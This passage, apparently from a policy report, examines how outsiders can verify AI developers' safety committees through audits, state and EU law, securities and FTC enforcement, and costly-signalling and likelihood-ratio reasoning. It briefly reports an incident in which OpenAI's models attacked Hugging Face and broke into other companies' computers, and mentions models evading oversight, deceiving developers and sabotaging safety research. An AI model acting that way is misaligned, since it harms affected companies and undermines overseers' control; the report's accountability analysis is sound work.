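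Transluce may still learn about the committee incidentally if it disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions. It can take such a dispute to the committee, and would then find out whether anyone replied, how quickly, and whether the members overruled management. It could also publish when it delivered its full report and whether the committee asked any questions. This would reveal no trade secrets, and it would be the first outside evidence from these assessments of how the committee handles what it receives.

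### Independence and who pays

Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening is normal for people who will see secrets, but it would also let a company keep out a critic, so it would help if assessors reported any rejections.

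An unpaid assessor can still depend on the company for access. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it after reading the first report. This may not influence Transluce's staff at all, but a reader can't tell from the report alone. A longer contract, signed before the first findings, would reduce the pressure.

The other assessors also have ties to OpenAI. Apollo has done several joint studies with OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work, which seems fair because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Such work may make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an independent check.

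Companies usually pay for their own financial audits, so payment alone doesn't discredit a review. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors are tempted to be lenient to keep large clients, but need a good reputation to win new ones. The conflict is worse when the reviewer sells the company something else. An evaluation firm that is paid to test a developer's models and also reviews the developer's compliance would risk both contracts by reporting a failure. The Future of Life Institute's experts raised a similar concern about outside testers paid by OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the institute now asks companies about their financial ties to evaluators.

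Brundage and colleagues would tighten the rules for auditors as the assurance level rises. At level 1, auditors would only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2, they would also have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, avoid relying on one client for too much of their income, and publish their terms of engagement. From level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

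Scorecards avoid most of these problems because their makers need neither money nor access from the companies, but the makers have other leanings. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks it grades, and one of its scorecard's 37 indicators gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. But it publishes the evidence its experts used, so a reader who distrusts a grade can review the same material and reach a different one. In an embedded assessment, much of the evidence stays inside the company, so readers can mainly check the terms of access. Transluce has promised to set out its terms in its final report, using the AI Evaluator Forum's standard form, AEF-1.

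## Legal duties to disclose, and penalties for false claims

Outside assessors work on terms the developer accepts. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, they agreed to cover only 18 days and not to examine how well the company had responded, Mission Local reported. Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. A regulator with the legal power to demand documents doesn't need the company's consent.

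A company's claim about its safety committee is more credible if someone has the power to check it and to punish the company if it is false. A dishonest company will consider both the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. If it expects a one in ten chance of a $1 million fine, lying costs it $100,000 on average, which a large developer would hardly notice.

| Law | What it requires on governance | Who can demand proof | Main penalty |
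|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published account of how the company approaches "internal governance practices" | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, "in detail", plus a filing on owners and contacts | Attorney general, a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | An account of who is responsible for the most serious risks | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
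| US securities law | Accurate information on directors, committees and major risks when selling shares to the public | SEC, investors who sue | Investors' losses, plus fines |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | No set disclosures, but a ban on deceiving consumers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order, then fines for breaking it |

### California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its strictest duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including how they review risks before a release and how their internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework. The law doesn't require them to set up a committee, name any members or publish any decisions.

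With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, and the other steps it took to follow the framework.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company is following its framework. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless falsehood would not qualify. A company that breaks its own framework can't use this exemption, even if it acted in good faith, because the exemption covers only statements.

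This gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose the hypothetical developer's framework had required the Model Safety Board to approve every model before release. Because the board only "noted" the April launch, the company would have violated its framework and could owe up to $1 million. If the framework had said only that the company "maintains appropriate governance practices", the same launch might not have violated it.

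Even the smallest company under these duties could pay the maximum fine for one violation with less than a day's revenue, since $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit might do more damage than the fine.

An earlier version of the act would have required yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their frameworks, starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final act has no such requirement. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a later Assembly analysis.

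*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes the act's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify them. Its co-authors include Cuéllar, a former Anthropic trustee who now works for the company. Verification is the weaker part of this approach, because no agency has a routine right under the act to read a committee's minutes or sit in on its meetings. The attorney general would have to open an investigation first.

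At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. An official from the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told the same hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Most of the act's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer, except in tests designed to provoke deception.

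Later that month OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The *OpenAI Report Card* lists independent audits among the company's proposals. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since audits could expose its own failures. But the company could commission an audit of its safety committees without waiting for a law.

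### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the changes lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

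The two states' requirements for safety frameworks differ slightly in wording, although Morrison Foerster, a law firm, also describes the required frameworks as identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the text published by the New York State Senate requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. If New York's courts take "in detail" seriously, a company may have to explain which body reviews a model and what happens when that body objects.

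Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and every company must name three contacts. A company that fails to correct false information can owe $1,000 a day. The statement does not have to name the members of the developer's safety committee.

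The office could change that without a new law, because it has the power to make rules that require companies to report or publish more if this would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring companies to disclose the names of committee members and the dates of their meetings would answer three of the six questions, and a false answer could lead to a fine.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of harm on a large scale. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. CIO Dive notes that developers must prepare technical documentation for EU officials to review. The Commission can request more, and can fine companies that break the act or supply misleading information.

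The EU rules have led OpenAI to name another body with a role in safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the directors of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for overseeing systemic risk "for EU purposes". Outsiders can look up the directors' names, because Irish companies must register them. They would find it much harder to learn whether the directors receive the test results from San Francisco or could delay a release in Europe.

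### Securities law

A company that sells shares to the public faces a stricter rule on false statements than the one in SB 53. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought the shares can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors can also be liable unless they made a reasonable effort to check the statement's accuracy. This rule covers what Anthropic wrote in its S-1 about its board's safety and risk committee.

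Securities law protects investors, so a false statement violates it only if it would be important to someone deciding whether to buy shares. A false claim that a committee had approved a flagship model might well meet that test. A phrase such as "we take safety seriously" probably would not, because American courts often treat such statements as too vague for anyone to rely on.

Safety claims can lead to penalties. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after the aircraft's crashes. The charges did not address how Boeing's directors had supervised safety before the crashes.

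OpenAI will face the same rules if it goes ahead with its plan to sell shares in 2027 or sooner. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look closely at Sam Altman's business dealings before the sale, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. When OpenAI's registration statement appears, an outsider should compare it with what the company now claims about its committees. If a claim is missing or weaker, the company's lawyers may have doubted that they could defend it.

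### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, even if no AI law applies. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that on 14 October 2026 the FTC served demands on OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands are part of an investigation and don't show that either company did anything wrong.

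If a committee discussed an incident, its papers may fall within the FTC's request for documents, and the FTC could learn when the members first heard about it. But the FTC could punish a false claim about the committee itself only if it showed that the claim was likely to affect consumers' choices. Few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's committees, although a business or a school might.

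An FTC order can also require a company to create a governance body. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier order on privacy, and had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and accept regular outside assessments. A company that set up such a committee only on paper would be breaching the order.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has written one safety framework voluntarily and another to comply with the law, so outsiders can compare what it promises in each. The current version of the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to satisfy SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer document "watered-down".

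| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Determines which threats to consider, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations and may propose changes to the framework |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
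| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
| Most dangerous capabilities | OpenAI stops further development | OpenAI does not release a model while the remaining risk is too high |
| Loss of control over a model | No separate category | A separate category with three risk tiers |

The first four entries for the *Preparedness Framework* follow Not For Private Gain's account. The last follows the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies.

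The legal framework is particularly vague about who decides whether a model can be used or released. OpenAI writes that a model "may be approved" for internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but doesn't name anyone who approves it. The section on responsibility mostly assigns legal compliance to two subsidiaries and refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more on release decisions. OpenAI mentions the Safety and Security Committee only once, as a body to which staff will present important changes to the framework "for oversight". It doesn't mention the committee's power to stop a release, which it accepted in agreements with two state attorneys general.

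OpenAI's document may also fall short of SB 53 because it covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for the risk of models evading oversight. The California law requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and gives that risk as one example.

OpenAI says the documents have different purposes. In its announcement of the new framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", while the new framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. OpenAI also says it keeps them apart because the laws apply above certain amounts of computing power and define catastrophic risk in their own way.

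This explanation is reasonable, and the new document is not weaker in every respect. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, and it commits OpenAI to writing down why it considers each model's risks acceptable. An investigator could ask for that justification, compare its date with the model's release date, and check whether it reflected the Safety Advisory Group's advice. A single binding framework might also have led OpenAI to weaken its voluntary promises.

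Still, OpenAI was less specific about its Safety Advisory Group in the legal framework, where breaking a promise can lead to a fine, than in the *Preparedness Framework*. One would expect this if liability makes companies cautious, but it is only one comparison, and the documents' different purposes could explain some of the gap. An outsider who wants to know how far OpenAI will commit itself should give more weight to the legal framework, and treat the extra promises in the *Preparedness Framework* as harder to enforce.

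The commitments in OpenAI's voluntary framework may be partly enforceable. OpenAI writes that this framework and its legally required one "together describe" its practices, and the required one refers to the voluntary one on release decisions. California's attorney general could argue that this makes at least the appendix binding. Securities and consumer law could also apply to false statements about either document.

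### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came before the legal framework existed. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project claimed that this rating required extra safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

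OpenAI responded that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It agreed that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

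Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable model had already led the world on tests of independent work. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

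The ambiguity makes a deliberate violation harder to prove, but it doesn't fully help OpenAI. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could have done that, but it instead explained the rule in the safety report for the model the rule affected. That makes it difficult to tell whether OpenAI was clarifying the rule or changing it to allow the release.

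The Safety Advisory Group's finding is also hard to assess from outside. OpenAI's statement is evidence that the group considered the model, and the company could face a penalty if that were false. But the statement doesn't show when the group met, what its members read, or whether any of them disagreed. An investigator should first request a dated record of the group's advice, which would show much of this.

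California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may have asked for it, but his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Bonta later announced a separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He had also been building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), so his office may now be better equipped for such cases.

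In September the Midas Project made another accusation, this time under the legal framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, although its framework describes a tier system. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with the law, and pointed to its published assessments under the *Preparedness Framework*.

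This accusation looks stronger than the first for loss of control, and weaker for other risks. SB 53 requires a company to publish the results of assessments made under its framework. If OpenAI had assessed the models for loss of control, it should have published a summary. If it hadn't assessed them, it may have broken the framework. For cyber risk, OpenAI published a rating of "critical" for Astra, though on the other framework's scale. For harmful manipulation, the legal framework defines no tiers that OpenAI could have assigned.

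OpenAI has some defense even on loss of control, because it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Those qualifications make the promise harder to enforce and less useful to an outsider.

### What regulators see and the public doesn't

Even when a company reports honestly, much of the information goes only to officials.

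| Record | Who receives it | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of risks from models used internally | California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Nothing |
| Report of a critical safety incident | The same office, within 15 days of discovery | A yearly summary without company names |
| Safety employee's report to the state | California's attorney general | A yearly summary without names |
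| OpenAI's full safety framework for the EU code | EU officials | The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI calls a summary |
| Documents and testimony for the FTC | FTC staff | Usually nothing unless a case follows |

Some of this secrecy is justified. An incident report might describe a weakness that attackers could use, and an employee might not come forward if their report could become public. SB 53 therefore exempts the Californian records in the table from the state's public records law. When a company removes sensitive passages from a document it has to publish, it must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can still ask for it.

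The secrecy also makes official silence hard to interpret. If the attorney general takes no action over GPT-5.3-Codex, he may have examined the Safety Advisory Group's records and found nothing wrong, or he may never have asked for them. Outsiders would find out only if he announced his findings or sued. They could at least ask his office to disclose publicly, after closing a case, whether investigators read the group's records or relied on the company's description of them.

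California's yearly summaries are due from January 2027. They could show that employees somewhere in the industry had reported serious concerns, but not which company's safety committee had received the same warnings.

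## Which signals are hard to fake

A fine for false statements makes a company's claims easier to believe, because only a company that lies expects to pay it. Economists and biologists have studied this idea as costly signalling. It can help outsiders decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence about a safety governance body.

### What keeps a signal honest

In the classic economic example, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), an employer can't tell which applicants are productive but can see how much education they have. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't change a worker's worth, but getting an amount *y* of it takes *y*/2 in money and effort for the more productive workers and *y* for the others.

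Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he doesn't get the education. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 for the same gain, so she does, and the employer can tell them apart. Any requirement between 1 and 2 would work, because everyone would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one.

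A developer that wants people to trust its safety board is in a similar position to the applicant. Call the board a sham if the company keeps it only for show. A signal separates real boards from shams when, for the company sending it:

cost to a sham > benefit of being believed > cost to a real body

Signalling can also be wasteful. If half the workers in Spence's example belong to each group, all of them would be better off if nobody could signal, because the employer would then pay everyone 1.5. Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 only increases the burden on the productive workers. Outsiders should therefore ask for the least burdensome signal that still separates the two kinds of board, and shouldn't require a company to cancel a good model just to prove that its board could.

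Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that cost alone doesn't make a signal honest. Honesty depends, in their account, on whether weak and strong animals face different costs, or get different benefits, from the same signal, and punishing cheats can also keep signals honest. They reject Amotz Zahavi's 1975 "Handicap Principle", which holds that signals such as a peacock's tail are honest because they are a burden, and which became the leading explanation of honest signals in animals. The mathematical model in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* even allows for honest signals that cost the sender nothing.

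A company's spending on a safety council is weak evidence that the council is real, because a sham council can have the same fees, offices and conferences.

### Four signals compared

The figures in this table are invented. They assume that a developer gains $10 million if outsiders believe its safety board works.

| Signal | Cost with a real board | Cost with a sham board | Does it separate them? |
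|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | $10,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Famous member | $0.5 million | $3 million | No |
| Published refusal of an important release | $5 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Published refusal of a product the company was about to drop | $0.1 million | $0.1 million | No |
| Open door to auditors | $2 million | $20 million | Yes |

A press release costs both companies the same. A legal penalty could make false statements more expensive, but California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, far below the $10 million benefit.

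Both companies pay a famous member a fee of $0.5 million. The company with the sham also runs a 10% risk that the member resigns in public. A resignation would cost it $25 million, so the risk costs it $2.5 million on average, which is still less than it gains. The signal would be stronger if the member were known for reading the test results and had resigned from a position before, because a sham would then be more likely to lead to a public resignation.

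A board's published refusal to release a product can help show that the board is real, because the delay has a higher net cost for a company that doesn't care about the harm it prevents. Suppose the delay would cost each of two companies $50 million in lost sales. The company with a real board expects the delay to prevent harm that it values at $45 million, so its net cost is $5 million. The other company doesn't care about the harm, so its net cost is the full $50 million. But if a company was about to drop the product anyway, the refusal costs it nothing and doesn't show whether its board is real.

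An audit costs each company $2 million in fees and staff time. The company with the sham governance body also faces a 60% chance of exposure, which would cost it $30 million. An audit is therefore the cheapest of these signals that can tell the two companies apart.

Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. A company with a sham board could safely admit auditors who look only at its models, so an offer to admit auditors is a signal about the board only if it includes access to the board's papers and members.

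### Pricing a real refusal

Outsiders rarely know what a developer lost because of a refusal. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

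Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra, the model at the centre of the announcement, went to a first group of organisations on 3 September. That was 27 days after OpenAI determined that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Outsiders don't know when Astra would have launched otherwise, so they can't tell how much of that time was delay or whether the sacrifices were as large as they sound.

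A company can also gain from holding back. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares. Some investors might reward caution and others might punish lost time. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

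In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the decision had elements of a publicity stunt. It argued that a company whose model outperforms its rivals' has little to lose by holding it back and may gain from the attention. Anthropic's caution may still have been justified, as the article accepts, but the decision is weaker evidence of caution than a delay that let a competitor get ahead.

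None of this shows that a committee made the decision. OpenAI's August post doesn't name one, and Beaumont attributes the September delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. The delays are evidence that the company will sometimes put safety ahead of its schedule, but much weaker evidence that its committees can make it do so.

### When the company pays

Political scientists who study how governments make threats and promises believable have sorted costly signals by when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on what it does later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes four types, and in 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied them to AI. A developer could use each of them to support a claim about its safety board:

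| Type of cost | When the company pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | It has already delayed a release |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its promise | It pays a deposit, which it gets back if auditors find a review for every release |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | It signs a five-year contract for yearly audits |
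| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | It publishes a safety framework that the law obliges it to follow |

Quek tested all four in experiments. For three of them, a low-cost signal was no more credible than one with no cost, and only a high-cost signal raised credibility. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low, which is a point in favour of deposits. No major AI developer seems to have tried these. But the experiments measured what people believed about threats between states. They don't show whether those beliefs were correct, or whether investors and regulators would react to AI companies in the same way.

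A commitment is only as credible as it is hard to undo, and a company can usually undo a voluntary one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the voluntary commitments of leading AI developers as the weakest institutional design of those it examined. Developers revise these commitments on their own, and when one company lowers its standards, competition pushes others to follow. If a company's internal safety governance fails, no outside body takes over. A promise is a better signal if someone other than the company decides whether it was broken.

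### Structures adopted for appearance

The signalling model assumes that a company with a sham board knows the board is a sham, but a company may also have a board that does nothing without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations often adopt departments, job titles and procedures because society expects responsible organisations to have them. These structures bring legitimacy, funding and protection from blame whether or not they improve the work.

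One of their examples is the No Smoking sign. A building's owner needs the signs to avoid accusations of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. Another is a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner. The name attracts grants and better students, but the university gets less teaching for its money. A former central banker or a well-known scientist on a safety board could serve a similar purpose for an AI developer.

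An organisation that adopts such structures often separates them from its daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. If managers applied the official rules strictly, they would obstruct the work or expose contradictions between the rules. So goals stay vague, staff sort out problems informally, and everyone assumes that colleagues are doing their jobs properly. Data on results also tend to disappear. Meyer and Rowan observe, for example, that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

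Meyer and Rowan's "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977) predicts that organisations that adopt formal structures to appear legitimate will try to minimise inspection, both by their own managers and by outsiders. It also suggests that outsiders often cooperate, because accepting a certificate or an organisation chart is easier than checking it. For example, a regulator might ask for a safety board's charter but never for its minutes.

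Meyer and Rowan based their theory largely on schools, hospitals and government agencies, whose output is hard to measure. The theory fits AI safety boards well in that respect, since a good board mostly prevents accidents, and accidents that don't happen are hard to count. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in the same industry to have similar structures but different practices. If lawmakers and customers come to expect every AI developer to have a safety committee, outsiders will learn even less from the existence of one than they do now.

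But decoupled organisations aren't necessarily dishonest or useless. Staff who believe in the official structure may work hard, out of public view, to make things turn out well, and Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether the overall result is good or bad.

A company that sincerely but wrongly believes its board works may invite auditors in because it doesn't expect them to find problems. Outsiders should therefore treat the invitation as only a modest signal that the board works and wait for the findings, which would reveal an idle board whether or not the company knew about it.

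### Combining evidence with likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way and does not help determine whether the claim is true.

An invented developer has a Release Council. An outsider initially thinks the council is as likely to work as to be a sham, so the odds are 1 to 1. The outsider then learns four things and multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each. All the probabilities in this table are illustrative guesses.

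| Evidence | Chance if the council works | Chance if it is a sham | Likelihood ratio | Odds after this evidence | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes a list of members | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 1.19 to 1 | 54% |
| Members separately confirm a recent meeting | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 3.56 to 1 | 78% |
| A witness swears that the council delayed a release | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 35.6 to 1 | 97% |
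| One release skipped the council's review | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 7.1 to 1 | 88% |

To turn odds into a probability, divide the odds by the odds plus one. Here that is 7.125 ÷ 8.125, or about 88%.

The member list barely matters, because most sham councils would publish one too. The sworn evidence matters most because a sham would so rarely produce it, even though half of all working councils would never produce any. The skipped review then divides the odds that the council is genuine by five. This single failure shouldn't convince an outsider that the council is a sham, but it cancels much of the support that the testimony provided.

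Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that for someone who already knows whether the council works, learning one piece doesn't make another more or less likely. Suppose the outsider discovers that the council's chair wrote the members' replies for them and is also the sworn witness. The replies and the testimony then both rest on the chair's word. If the replies add nothing to the testimony, the outsider should remove their factor of 3, which lowers the probability from 88% to 70%.

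The final probability also depends heavily on the guesses. Companies delay releases for many reasons, such as bugs or a shortage of chips, so a company with a sham council could truthfully describe how the council voted for a delay that was coming anyway. If the chance of such evidence from a sham is 0.2 instead of 0.05, the final probability is 64%. A sceptic who started at 10% instead of 50%, and accepted the other original figures, would end at 44%.

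The 88% figure should therefore not be quoted as a measurement. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumption matters most. In this case, an outsider with a week to spare should spend it investigating the delayed release rather than confirming the member list.

### Ranking the signals

The table below ranks signals from hardest to easiest to fake. The order is a matter of judgement, and the signals that are hardest to fake aren't always the most informative. A securities filing, for example, is hard to fake but contains little information about what happens in meetings.

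| Signal | What it shows | How a company could fake it | What faking would cost | Questions it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that an auditor has matched to outside records of releases | The body reviewed models before the public could use them | Alter its own records and get customers or cloud providers to alter theirs | Very high: many people would have to lie | Does it meet? Does it decide? Are its decisions followed? |
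| An audit of the body's papers, with staff interviews | What members knew and did | Hide papers and coach staff | High, and one honest employee could expose it | All six |
| Sworn evidence of a costly delay | The body could stop something the company wanted | Lie under oath, or stage the delay | High for perjury, lower for staging | Does it decide? Are its decisions followed? |
| Matching accounts from several members, given separately | The body meets and receives information | Agree on a story in advance | Moderate: any member could later retract it | Who sits on it? Does it meet? Is it informed? |
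| A securities filing | The body exists and has named members | Make a false statement to investors | Lawsuits and fines | Does it exist? Who sits on it? |
| An announced refusal, without records | The company held something back | Refuse a product it didn't want | Little | Does it decide? |
| Minutes from the company, without other records | The company's account of a meeting | Write them afterwards | Little, unless someone checks | Does it meet? Is it informed? |
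| A famous member | Someone with a reputation agreed to join | Hire a name and provide no information | A fee, and the risk of a resignation | Who sits on it? |
| A press release or web page | The company says the body exists | Write one | Almost nothing | Does it exist? |

The best evidence usually has at least one of four features: it damages the company, as Boeing's attendance records did when they showed directors missing briefings; it comes from several people who learned what they know independently; outsiders can check it against events the company doesn't control; or someone can punish the company if it is false.

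Spence's distinction between signals and "indices" helps explain why outside events are so useful. An index is something an observer can see but a job applicant can't change, such as age. A customer's own records of when it began using a model are close to an index for the developer.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that the "natural" signals organisations produce in their ordinary work can be more informative than commitments outsiders extract from them. The invitations and emails that surround a real committee meeting are signals of this kind. But a company that learned what outsiders were looking for could produce them deliberately.

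### Could companies stage refusals?

If outsiders treat refusals as the best proof that a board works, more companies may stage them by giving the board hopeless products to reject. Penn and Számadó describe how deception leads to a similar arms race between animals that send signals and those that receive them.

A witness to a delay would be much weaker evidence if developers often staged delays. Suppose 40% of shams could produce such a witness, compared with 5% before. The oath wouldn't help, because the witness could be telling the truth about a staged delay. The likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 1.25, and the outsider's final probability in the Release Council example would drop from 88% to 47%.

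An auditor could ask for the plans the company had made before the refusal. If it had promised customers a date, reserved computing capacity and booked advertising, the delay probably cost it something. Such plans are difficult to invent afterwards because customers and suppliers have copies.

Auditors can also check whether the board's refusals match the safety test results. A real board should object most often to the models that did worst in safety tests, especially tests run by outsiders. A company that stages refusals will tend to stage them for its least valuable products, which usually won't be its most dangerous ones.

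Finally, outsiders can revise how much weight they give a signal after seeing what the developer does. In Spence's model, the employer sees how productive people are after hiring them, then adjusts the wages it offers for each level of education. Similarly, if a developer with a long record of announced refusals releases a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, outsiders should give its next refusal less weight.

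These replies mostly require access to plans and test results. Someone who sees only an announcement can't tell a staged refusal from a real one, so the announcement alone is weak evidence.

### Could disclosure make committees less frank?

Members may also stop speaking openly if they expect outsiders to read what they said. A director might not admit to being confused by a test result, and a safety researcher might soften a warning that could end up in a lawsuit. The real discussion could then move to private phone calls before the meeting. Meyer and Rowan would also expect some damage to morale, because inspection implies that people may not be acting competently and in good faith. CSET warns that using openness as a signal can conflict with the need for privacy and security.

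This objection is much stronger against publishing transcripts or full minutes than against publishing a one-line record of each review, because members can still argue freely if the public sees only what they decided.

An auditor can examine the rest in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give their full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and publish a summary or a redacted version. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets under controlled conditions with financial auditors, possible buyers and hired security testers.

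If an auditor has confidential access to a committee's papers, the public has to trust the auditor's judgement instead of reading the papers. Some committee members may also be less frank in front of an auditor. But the auditor can rely mainly on engineering records and the papers the committee received, which would not show which member said what.

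## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, checked question by question

Outsiders can see more of the Safety and Security Committee's work than usual because of a lawsuit, two state attorneys general and a serious accident. The record contains good evidence on whether the committee exists and who sits on it, fair evidence on whether it can delay a release, and poor evidence on what its members knew when OpenAI's models were breaking into other companies' computers.

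### How the committee got its powers

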